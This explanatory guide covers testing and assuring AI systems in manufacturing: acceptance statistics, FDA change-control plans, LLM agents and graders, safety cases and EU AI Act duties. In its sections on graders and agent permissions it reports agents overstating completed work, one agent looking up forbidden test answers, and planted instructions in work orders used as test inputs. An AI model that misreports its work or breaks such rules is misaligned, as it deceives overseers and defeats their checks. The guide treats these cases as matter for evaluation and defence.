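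Suppose the developers may try up to five versions and must stop as soon as one passes. After each failure they learn only that the version failed, not how it did on individual boards. The chance that an inadequate version passes is at most five times the chance for a single test, so the plant limits the chance to 1% per test to keep the total within 5%. A no-miss test then requires ln 0.01 / ln 0.98, or 228 defective boards per subgroup instead of 149. A test that permits some misses would fail a good model less often but need more boards. Once a version passes, the plant retires the test set. It can still use those boards to check that later versions still find old defects, but not to prove that they meet the pass marks.

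After the test, the new model runs beside the old one, but the plant doesn't act on its verdicts yet. To find out which model is better, the plant needs to test only the boards on which their verdicts differ. If 15 of those boards are defective, and the new model caught 12 of them while the old one caught three, the new model is probably better. Two equally good models would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one only 1.8% of the time. This comparison can't reveal defects that both models miss, so the plant has to keep testing a random sample of passed boards.

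### Changes approved in advance

A medical device manufacturer in the United States generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a model that improves with new data, this could mean a new application for every retraining. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes an alternative in which the manufacturer submits a plan for future changes with the device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. FDA reissued the guidance, which is not legally binding, in August 2025 and kept the plan's three-part structure.

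The plan begins by describing each change, which should be specific enough to test. Retraining on new data from the same patient population and accepting images from another make of scanner may both qualify. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will receive the same update.

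The next part, the modification protocol, covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update itself. It links each change to a particular test with acceptance criteria set in advance, and explains how users will learn about the update. The last part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce those risks.

If a retrained model misses one of the criteria, the manufacturer can't install it under the plan. If the manufacturer doesn't follow the plan, FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction. A significant change outside the plan is likely to need a new application.

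The approach works best for predictable changes. The board plant and its supplier could agree to retrain the model every three months on the same three board families, with fixed pass marks, a sealed test set and five days of silent running. The plan could not cover a fourth family, because adding one would change the intended use. The draft Annex 22 has no scheme for pre-approved changes, and it excludes models that keep learning in service. The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates, but it recognises that they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the updates can go.

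A plan also has to prevent small losses from adding up. If each new version's detection rate may be up to half a percentage point lower than the last, four updates could lower it from 99% to 97% without breaking the rule. The FDA guidance guards against a similar problem. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing its device with one already on the market must use the version of that device from before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the modified version in a later application. The board plant should likewise test every version against the original pass marks as well as against the model it replaces.

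## Systems built on general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can attempt thousands of tasks, while the board plant's camera system does only one. A firm can build such a model into an assistant that answers questions, an agent that acts through software, or a robot. The methods for verifying the camera system still apply but are harder to use. Nobody can list every possible input, because staff can type anything. The same question may get different answers on different days, and a supplier that runs the model on its own servers may replace it. Because the supplier sells the model for almost any use, the firm that deploys it has to define the purpose.

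### A purpose too broad to test

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug maker in Michigan, used AI agents without defining a testable purpose for them. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the company told inspectors in October 2025 that it used the agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents wrote its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, and the company failed to review these documents.

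Purolea had also sold drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes products to specification. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and finished drugs that nobody had tested for microbes, so AI was far from the only problem. Purolea has stopped production. If it resumes and uses AI for such work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear every output.

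DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time FDA cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI in its manufacturing duties. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth warning letter to mention AI, which is compatible with DLA Piper's claim. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), the lawyer Kalie Richardson argues that FDA objects to the missing review rather than to drafting with AI, and the letter's wording supports her.

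Reviewing the documents might not have been enough, though. A reviewer can find mistakes in a procedure, but wouldn't have noticed that Purolea had left out process validation altogether if they relied on the same agent to list the company's duties. A request like "Help us comply with FDA rules" can't be tested because there is no list of right answers to check against. A testable request would be "Compare this procedure with the attached 40 requirements and report any that it omits", provided someone who knows the rules wrote the list.

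### Narrowing the purpose to tasks

Suppose the board plant wants an assistant for its maintenance technicians. It could limit the purpose to three tasks (all entries invented):

| Task | What the assistant may do | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Find past repairs of a machine | Read work orders | Every matching work order and no others |
| Name the likely fault | Read work orders and sensor data, then choose one of 20 fault codes or "not enough data" | The fault that the repair later confirmed |
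| Draft a work order | Save a draft for a technician to approve | The right machine, fault code and parts |

The assistant should refuse everything else, including requests to change the camera system's threshold. Technicians could also enter the machine number, alarm code and time in a form instead of typing a question. This makes the inputs far more uniform, although the notes in old work orders will still vary.

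### Building a task set from plant records

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a task set of this kind for the chillers and air-handling units of a data centre. The team had 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 descriptions of how equipment fails and 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. Over 18 months, they worked with reliability engineers to write 141 tasks, each with a question in an operator's words and a description of what a correct response must contain.

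One task is to forecast how much energy Chiller 9 will use in the week of 27 April 2020. The chiller was off the week before, so its power readings for that week are all zero, and the correct response is that there isn't enough data for a forecast. Such tasks are easy to leave out because people tend to collect answerable questions.

The board plant can take completed work orders, hide the technician's diagnosis and give the assistant only what was known when the alarm sounded. It must also remove those work orders from the records the assistant can search, or the assistant could look up the answers. Technicians sometimes enter the wrong fault code, so the plant should use cases in which the replaced part confirmed the fault.

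A model may have seen public test sets in training, which is another reason to prefer private records. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could name 22 of 24 public maintenance datasets from their documentation alone, though they found no sign that this explained its good results. If a plant has few records of a rare fault, it can generate more cases with software. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) explores this approach. The plant should report results for generated cases separately, because those cases contain only what the software's designers thought of.

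### Repeating runs

Only repeated runs of the same tasks can show whether an assistant fails at random or always on particular tasks. Suppose an assistant gives a correct result on 90% of tasks when it tries each one once. If every task has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, five technicians who ask the same question will all get a correct answer only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the assistant always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, all five will get a correct answer 90% of the time, and the plant can exclude the kind of task that fails from the assistant's intended purpose.

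A measure called pass^k gives the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. After n runs with c successes, the estimate for one task is

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n runs)

With seven successes in eight runs, pass^4 is 35/70, or 50%. The plant then averages the estimates over all tasks. Patel and colleagues recommend this measure because industrial users need consistent behaviour and can't keep retrying, but they report results only for k = 1, the ordinary success rate.

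Repeated runs don't replace a variety of tasks. Running each of 50 tasks ten times gives 500 results, but runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. If the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is 0.6, the correction used for boards from the same production run gives 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), which is equivalent to about 78 separate tasks.

Chen and colleagues measured run-to-run variation in September and October 2026. They gave AI agents data from some machines and two hours to write a program that diagnoses faults or predicts failures in other machines. When they repeated the whole experiment, no leading agent's average over the 24 datasets moved by more than 1.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but two runs of the same agent on a single dataset could differ by more than 30 points. A stable published average therefore gives little assurance to a plant that needs a good result on its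 own machine.

They did not record which snapshots of the models the suppliers were running, so the exact versions behind these scores are unknown. A plant should save the version, settings and instructions with every run, and ask the supplier for a version that will not change without notice. The plant can also run the same 100 tasks every week to check for changes in performance. If the assistant normally succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an alarm set to sound at 17 or more failures will go off falsely about once a year. If the success rate drops to 80%, the alarm has an 81% chance of sounding each week.

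### Grading the answers and checking the grader

Software can check a fault code, but someone has to judge a written work order. Many researchers give this job to another AI model, which then needs a test of its own. Patel and colleagues had four experts grade a sample of 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 69% of the time, and its Cohen's kappa was 0.44. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

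κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, agreed with the experts much better and became the main grader, but it was also one of the seven models under test, so it graded its own outputs. A plant can avoid this conflict by choosing a grader from a different supplier.

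A high percentage of agreement can mislead for the same reason that plain accuracy can. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, used GPT-5.1 to judge whether papers about robot models met a list of 149 criteria. An expert judged three of the papers independently. The published rates and totals imply these counts:

| | GPT-5.1: criterion met | GPT-5.1: not met |
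|---|---|---|
| Expert: criterion met | 24 | 7 |
| Expert: not met | 8 | 408 |

The grader and the expert agreed on 432 of 447 decisions, or 96.6%. A grader that always answered "not met" would have agreed with the expert 93.1% of the time. Chance agreement is 86.9%, so kappa is 0.74, which is good but less impressive than 96.6%. The table also separates bad answers that were passed from good answers that were failed, and passing a bad answer is usually the worse error for a plant.

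A more direct test is to give the grader deliberate mistakes. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic evaluator for programs that run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that switch motors, conveyors and grippers. The evaluator detected the intended fault in all 542 programs with known faults. It also passed 72 correct programs that differed from the reference solutions, so it doesn't reject a good answer just because it is unusual. The board plant could likewise add work orders with the wrong machine or part to the ones the grader checks. If the grader rejects 59 out of 59, the plant can be 95% confident that the grader misses fewer than about 5% of such mistakes.

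The grader should also check what the assistant did rather than what it reported. In an automated analysis of 881 runs, Patel and colleagues found 122 cases in which an agent overstated how much of the task it had completed. If the board plant's assistant reports that it saved a work order, the grader needs to look for that order in the maintenance system.

Checks written by the model under test are weak evidence, because they can repeat its mistakes. Kim and colleagues describe an AI workflow that wrote both a controller program for handing a workpiece to a receiver and the properties to check the program against. Both the program and the properties required the receiver to confirm receipt before the workpiece was released, but the receiver could only do so afterwards. The program therefore passed its checks, then waited forever for the confirmation.

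### Keeping an agent to its permitted tasks

The most reliable way to stop an agent from doing something is to deny it access. If the assistant's account can't write to the camera system, the assistant can't change the threshold, whatever text the model produces. An engineer can test this like any other software permission, by logging in with that account and trying to change the threshold.

Permissions can't enforce every limit. The assistant has to be able to save drafts, so it could draft an order for the wrong machine. It could also advise a technician to raise the threshold by hand. To test for such breaches, the plant needs a set of requests that the assistant should refuse. These should include tasks that the assistant can complete only by exceeding its authority, and old work orders whose notes contain instructions such as "close all open alarms". The plant should log every action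 that the assistant attempts, including those that the software blocks, and compare the log with the list of permitted actions. If there are no breaches in 299 requests, the plant can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below 1% for similar requests, but this doesn't cover requests written by someone trying to trick the assistant.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem. Their agents could use the internet, and the rules forbade them to look for test data or answers, but nothing blocked them. The researchers scanned the commands from every run and found one breach, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked up how long a hidden bearing test lasted and wrote a figure into its program. The figure was wrong and lowered the model's score. The scan covered only addresses that appeared in commands or their printed output, so it could have missed other breaches.

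### Agents that build diagnostic programs

The scores for leading agents come from the same experiment. Chen and colleagues split the 24 datasets into 58 tests, most of which held out whole machines. The score is the share of a simple baseline's error that the agent's program removes, so 50 means half the error. Programs that do worse than the baseline score zero. The researchers also recalculated the scores with a floor of −100, which penalises harmful programs:

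| Agent (September–October 2026) | Score | Score with a floor of −100 | Runs with no working program | Runs worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 33.8 | 0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 | 37.7 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 | 30.9 | 0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 | 17.5 | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 4 (local) | 16.5 | 0.0 | 3.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.6 (local) | 14.3 | 0.8 | 29.3% | 27.6% |

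Conventional software that automatically searches for a good model scored at most 18.7. Astra also implemented 20 published methods, and only six of the 30 resulting programs beat its own designs. These are strong results, but about one in twelve of Astra's programs was worse than the baseline. Kimi ranks above Astra when the score counts harm, although the difference is within the noise. "Local" marks models small enough to run on a plant's own hardware, which matters where data may not leave the site.

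In one dataset, researchers had introduced faults into several air-handling units on the same schedule, so the date and time of day predicted the fault. Most of the leading agents used this shortcut, which was similar to the stickers on the board plant's training photographs. Testing on held-out machines could not reveal it because they shared the schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less.

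Such an agent gives the plant an ordinary program that no longer changes. The plant can apply the same acceptance test, stress tests and monitoring to this program as to the camera system, however unpredictable the agent was.

### Agents that control equipment

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published a test of six language models, which wrote PLC programs for 100 machine-control tasks in simulated plants. Each program had to work under several conditions, such as a slower gripper, for a total of 473 cases. The researchers counted completed tasks and safety violations separately, because a program can finish its task and still move a machine when it shouldn't.

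GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy and medium cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. On hard tasks that involved moving devices, 65% of its runs in the simulator broke a safety rule. A typical mistake is to close a gripper, wait a fixed time and then raise the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece.

Simple checks did not catch most of these faults. With GPT-5.5, 37% of the cases whose program passed a check of its format and its input and output signals still ended in a failed task or a safety violation. The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 31%, but fewer of its programs passed the check. Across all cases, about 62% were free of failures and violations with GPT-5.5, compared with 57% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

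In this test, the models had one attempt at each program and got no feedback from the simulator, whereas an engineer would let them correct their mistakes. Four workflows that added checking and revision brought no consistent improvement, but they didn't use simulator feedback either. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, and nobody has compared the simulated equipment's responses with those of real machines.

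*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic et al., 2026) distinguishes agents that write a fixed production sequence in advance from agents that operate the machines live. Live agents can respond to unforeseen faults. In the paper's simulation of a six-module factory, agents diagnosed faults without any instructions for handling failures. The test had only nine challenges, and even success on all of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that such agents succeed on at least 72% of similar challenges. A plant can test a fixed sequence before using it, but it would have to test a live agent's behaviour in every situation the agent might face. The safety functions therefore need to sit in separate equipment that the agent can't override.

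### Robots driven by general-purpose models

A robotic foundation model turns camera images and instructions into movements, and the same model can learn many tasks or control different robots. In March 2026, Kube and colleagues assessed 324 of these models against 149 criteria derived from publications on industrial robotics. The criteria include safety, precision, speed of response and what the robot does when a sensor fails.

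The highest-scoring model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 criteria, or 12%. An expert who rated it separately also counted 18. About half of the 324 models met the criterion for handling several tasks, but only 3.4% met even one criterion for safety and compliance, and 4.9% met one for real-time performance.

A score of 12% does not mean that a robot is 12% ready for a factory, because the criteria have equal weight even though some require near-certainty and others concern logging or documentation that the firm installing the robot could add. GPT-5.1 also judged only what the papers reported, not robots at work. Still, the assessment shows that a buyer will find very little published evidence on safety, and the buyer can use its criteria as questions for a supplier.

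The plant still has to test the system on its own task. If it wanted a robot to move flagged boards to the inspector's bench, it could require 299 consecutive transfers without a drop, covering all its board families and lighting conditions. A separate safety system should stop the robot when someone comes too close, even if the model fails.

### Should medicine makers be allowed to use generative models?

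PIC/S's draft Annex 22 excludes generative models, including language models, from the critical uses it covers. EMA has been reconsidering that exclusion.

Those who consider the exclusion prudent can point out that the draft relies on a description of the inputs and on the same input giving the same output. An assistant that accepts free text and runs on a supplier's servers provides neither. Human review is a poor substitute if reviewers don't notice the errors. Purolea's staff did not know enough to spot what was missing, and the quality team at the medicine maker with the risk-classification tool approved every wrong rating. An outright exclusion is also easy for an inspector to apply.

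The opposing view is that a manufacturer could validate a fixed version of the model. It would keep a copy on its own computers, lock the settings and restrict the answers to "high", "medium", "low" and "undecided". The model would then work as a classifier, so the test that allows no misses on 149 high-risk cases per subgroup would work for it as it does for the camera system. Nobody can list every possible input to such a model, but the same is true of image models, which the draft accepts.

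This argument is convincing when the model chooses from a short list of answers, if the manufacturer makes two checks. It has to check repeatability on the computer it will use, since rounding can differ between computers. It also has to test different wordings of the same event, since a model that always gives the same answer to the same text may still rate a deviation "high" in one technician's words and "low" in another's. Keeping the model on site may also mean using a weaker one. The local models did much worse than the leading agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, though the task there was to write a diagnostic program, which is far harder than choosing among four answers.

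The argument does not extend to agents or written procedures. They have too many possible outputs for a test to cover, so someone competent has to judge each output. The exclusion is sensible for those uses for now. A manufacturer can still have a general-purpose model write a fixed program and then validate the program, as long as the tests come from people who know the process and not from the model.

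## Assembling the evidence for assessors and regulators

The hypothetical board plant now has a statement of purpose, results for 12 subgroups, a trial with inspectors and months of monitoring records. An assessor still has to work out what these prove together. The plant can connect them in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence attached, that the system is fit for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

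### The parts of an assurance case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "The system flags at least 98% of defective boards from the first family on the first line under new lamps". The context includes the model version, the definition of a defective board and the brightness of a new lamp. The evidence might be a test in which the system caught all 149 defective boards. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. In this case, a system with a detection rate below 98% would have had at most a 5% chance of catching all 149.

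Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until each has direct evidence. They also record the assumptions the case relies on without proof, and often draw the whole structure as a diagram.

A defeater is a doubt that could undermine one of these steps. Boards returned by customers might show that the claim is false. Labelling errors might make the test result unreliable. The result might also be correct but fail to support the claim, for instance if all 149 boards came from the reject bin, which lacks the defects that inspectors overlook. A careful case lists each doubt, resolved or not, next to the step it threatens.

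### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and then fill in a template argument.

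In the first stage, scoping, engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements the machine-learning component must meet. They write these requirements without mentioning machine learning or any metric. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. Backup equipment and human supervision can reduce what the component has to do, but the engineers must also consider whether people will trust its output too readily.

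In **stage 2 (requirements)**, they translate each requirement into something measurable. For example, the box the model draws around a pedestrian might have to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The measurable requirements must always cover both performance and robustness. Expert judgment or simulation is then used to check whether a component that met them would behave as safely as intended. The jar plant needed this check because its measurable requirement had nothing to do with most of its leaks.

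In Stage 3, which covers data, the engineers specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure that was trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male, and an eye-disease study in which one model's errors fell by 30% when specialists settled disagreements over the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

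In the learning stage (stage 4), developers train several models, test them on the internal data and choose one. They log the reasons for their decisions. If no model meets the requirements, they return to the data or the requirements.

In stage 5, verification, people sufficiently independent of the developers check the chosen model on data the developers have never seen. Every requirement needs at least one test or formal proof. The more critical the model, the more independent the verifiers must be, up to working for a separate organisation.

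In stage 6, deployment, engineers install the model in the full system, test it in realistic scenarios and show that the system can cope with the errors they expect. In one example, a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of video frames decides by majority over several frames. If errors in five frames were unrelated, the majority would be right 94% of the time, but consecutive frames are so alike that the safety case would need evidence of the real gain. Every update goes through this stage again, so even a change approved in advance would need fresh evidence.

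*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and reports that the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. This shows that a team can complete the method, but not that systems with such a safety case cause fewer accidents.

### A short case for the circuit-board system

The board plant wants to claim that its camera system and inspectors together stop at least 95% of defective boards, as many as inspectors stopped before. The context is the three board families, the two lines and lamps at 80% to 100% of their original brightness. The main parts of the case might look like this (all results invented):

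| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system flags at least 98% of defective boards in every subgroup | No misses on 149 defective boards in each of 12 subgroups | The reject bin lacks the defects that inspectors overlook | The plant tested passed boards electrically and added the defective ones in proportion |
| Inspectors reject at least 96.9% of flagged defective boards | Four mistakes on 297 boards | Inspectors may become less careful after the trial | The plant repeats the trial after three and six months |
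| The system gives verdicts only in the stated conditions | It stopped when engineers dimmed a lamp or entered an unknown board code | The brightness sensor may drift | Maintenance staff compare it with a handheld meter every month |
| The installed model is the one the plant tested | The file's checksum matches, and known boards get the same scores | An update may change the image software | Engineers rerun the known boards after every update |

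The first two claims support the main one because 98% × 96.9% is about 95%. The risk of a false conclusion is still at most 5% with two tests. If the joint rate is really below 95%, at least one of the two claims must be false, and a false claim has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. This limit covers only bad luck in the choice of boards. If the case also depends on six untested assumptions, each with an independent 5% chance of being false, there is a 26% chance that at least one is false.

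The evidence still falls short of the 96% joint rate that the main customer's limit requires, but improvements and new tests could close that gap.

Test results also can't show whether 95% is good enough for the way customers use the boards. If a customer who puts them in kitchen timers starts putting them in hospital ventilators, the camera system's test results stay the same, but a missed defect could now kill a patient. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, taking into account the ventilator's alarms and backup circuits. In AMLAS, the correctness of the requirements from stage 1 is an explicit assumption that the safety case for the whole system has to justify. The board plant can't justify it alone, so it needs a written agreement in which customers state how they use the boards and report any change.

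### The danger of looking only for support

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-version programming experiment described earlier, has objected to safety cases because people who have to argue that a system is safe may look for evidence that it is, and stop when they have enough. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Its safety case had missed the danger. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave partly blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades.

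AMLAS is open to the same objection. Its templates start from the claim that the component meets its requirements and require supporting evidence. Its independent verification and log of expected errors offer some protection, but a team could complete every template without anyone seriously trying to disprove the top claim.

One remedy is to write down the defeaters, and the results that would make the plant withdraw each claim, before collecting evidence. Another is to have an independent reviewer try to defeat the case, with access to the raw data and the authority to order new tests. At the board plant, this reviewer might search for cracked boards that pass the camera instead of rereading the report on the 149 that the camera caught.

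Support for these remedies comes mainly from accidents and psychology, rather than from trials that compare safety cases written with and without them. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, people judged evidence with less bias when asked to consider the opposite than when asked to be fair. The participants were students judging research on topics such as the death penalty, so the result is only indirect support for a method meant for engineers.

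A plant can test its own reviewers by inserting flaws into a copy of the case, such as a test board that also appears in the training data. If the reviewers find all ten inserted flaws, the plant can be 95% confident that they would find at least 74% of similar flaws. They might still miss a kind of flaw that nobody thought to insert.

### Does the AI Act cover the system?

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a product such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product requires an outside assessment.

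The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, clarified that the term "safety component" excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control but includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. The board plant's system therefore falls outside the definition while its boards go into kitchen timers. If they go into ventilators, the exclusion no longer clearly applies. To meet the definition, the system would still have to be a component of a regulated product, and a camera that never leaves the factory may not be a component of a ventilator. The plant would need to find out how its customers use the boards and then get legal advice.

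### What Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15 require

Even a plant outside the high-risk category can use these articles as a checklist. The 2026 amendments left their wording unchanged. The provider, usually the supplier, is responsible for meeting all four:

| Article | What the provider must do | Evidence from the board plant |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Statement of purpose, pass marks and locked threshold |
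| 13, information for users | Supply instructions that state the purpose, the accuracy and the circumstances that can affect performance | Results by subgroup and the lower limit on lamp brightness |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against over-reliance, overrule it and stop it | Trial with inspectors and tests of the controls |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve appropriate levels throughout the system's life and declare the accuracy in the instructions | Acceptance tests, stress tests and monitoring |

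The firm that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has separate duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and ensure that any input data it controls suit the purpose. Human oversight therefore depends on both firms, because the supplier can build a stop button and explain when to use it, but only the plant can give the inspector enough time and authority to press it.

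Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. A detection rate of 98% could be appropriate for kitchen timers but far too low for ventilators. The provider has to justify the figure it chooses. An assurance case is a convenient way to do so, although the Act does not require one by that name.

A plant can also become the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A supplier that refuses can face a fine. However, these duties do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A buyer should look for this condition before signing, because it may be impossible to complete the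 case without the supplier's help.

### Later deadlines

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the high-risk duties, most of which would have applied from August 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through product law. The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

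Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers later units of the same type and model if the supplier lawfully sold at least one before the relevant date. A plant could therefore buy a system in 2029 that has never had to meet the high-risk duties. To check whether the exemption still applies, the buyer should ask when the design first went on sale and what has changed since.

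### Machinery leaves the direct regime

The amendments also moved machinery to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties no longer apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

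The change is meant to spare makers of robots or presses from having to follow two overlapping laws. The European Parliament and Council argue that a single law for the sector is simpler, and they require a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

In Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. It fears that the new rules will arrive late or leave something out. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC also points out that a standard can set out how to meet a legal requirement but can't add one that the law lacks.

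The objection is strongest if the Commission misses its deadline. If it meets the deadline, workers lose less than the ETUC's phrase "two-year limbo" suggests, because the AI Act's own duties for such products would also have started only in August 2028 under the new timetable. The forklift brake still counts as a safety component under the amended definition, since its purpose is to prevent injuries. The ETUC's concern here is that the definition will be narrowed further. The text of the new requirements matters most now, and the Parliament or the Council can block it within two months, or four if they extend the period.

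### What a harmonised standard proves

A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write and the European Commission then checks against the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives a "presumption of conformity" once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

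The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its reference to 14 October 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the presumption covers Article 17, on quality management, meaning the provider's procedures for design, testing, documentation and similar work.

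Existing certificates don't fully cover these procedures. *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, compares Article 17 with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Neither standard deals with reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities as Article 17 requires. BSI sells standards and certificates, so it benefits from demand for a new one, but a buyer can check these gaps against the text of the law.

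EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements on accuracy or robustness. A supplier could follow every procedure in the standard, record that its system detects 80% of defective boards, and still satisfy the standard. EN 18286 was the first standard to give any presumption under the Act, so none gave one under Article 15 before October 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, which published the standard, presents it as part of a wider set that will also support risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

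If a supplier claims a presumption of conformity for accuracy or robustness, the buyer should ask for the Official Journal reference and check which articles it covers. Standards without such a reference can still be useful. For instance, ISO/IEC 24029-2 can help engineers state exactly what they have proved about robustness. Even with a presumption under Article 15, the system would still need testing on the plant's own boards, because a general standard can't specify which defects matter there.

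### Aviation, rail and functional safety

Aviation also has its own route, in which the existing aviation authorities stay in charge. The Commission must still take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, began with systems that assist people. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's concept paper as the first usable guidance for such applications. Starting with these systems makes sense because a pilot or engineer can still catch some errors, but the experiments with inspectors and radiologists show that people's ability to do so has to be tested too.

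Railways are more cautious. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that the industry uses AI only where a failure would not threaten safety. General standards for functional safety, which cover equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, assume that engineers can examine a program's logic. One common check, measuring how much of the code the tests have run, reveals little about a neural network because the network runs much the same code for every image.

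The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) offers interim guidance, recommending safeguards in the surrounding system and monitoring during operation. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still under development. Meanwhile, if a separate device such as a light barrier guards against the dangerous failure, the safety case can rest mainly on that device, which engineers know how to test.

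### What a third-party certificate covers

Outside assessors are starting to offer services for AI systems, but their certificates cover very different things. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that BSI announced on 14 October 2026:

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Documentation, quality management and, where relevant, models and data | Preparation for the official assessment, until BSI gains the authority to perform it |
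| Language-model applications | Correctness, consistency with facts, relevance and toxicity of the finished application's output | An independent evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement |
| Risk management for one AI product | How the developer identifies and controls risks, based on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | A certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust |

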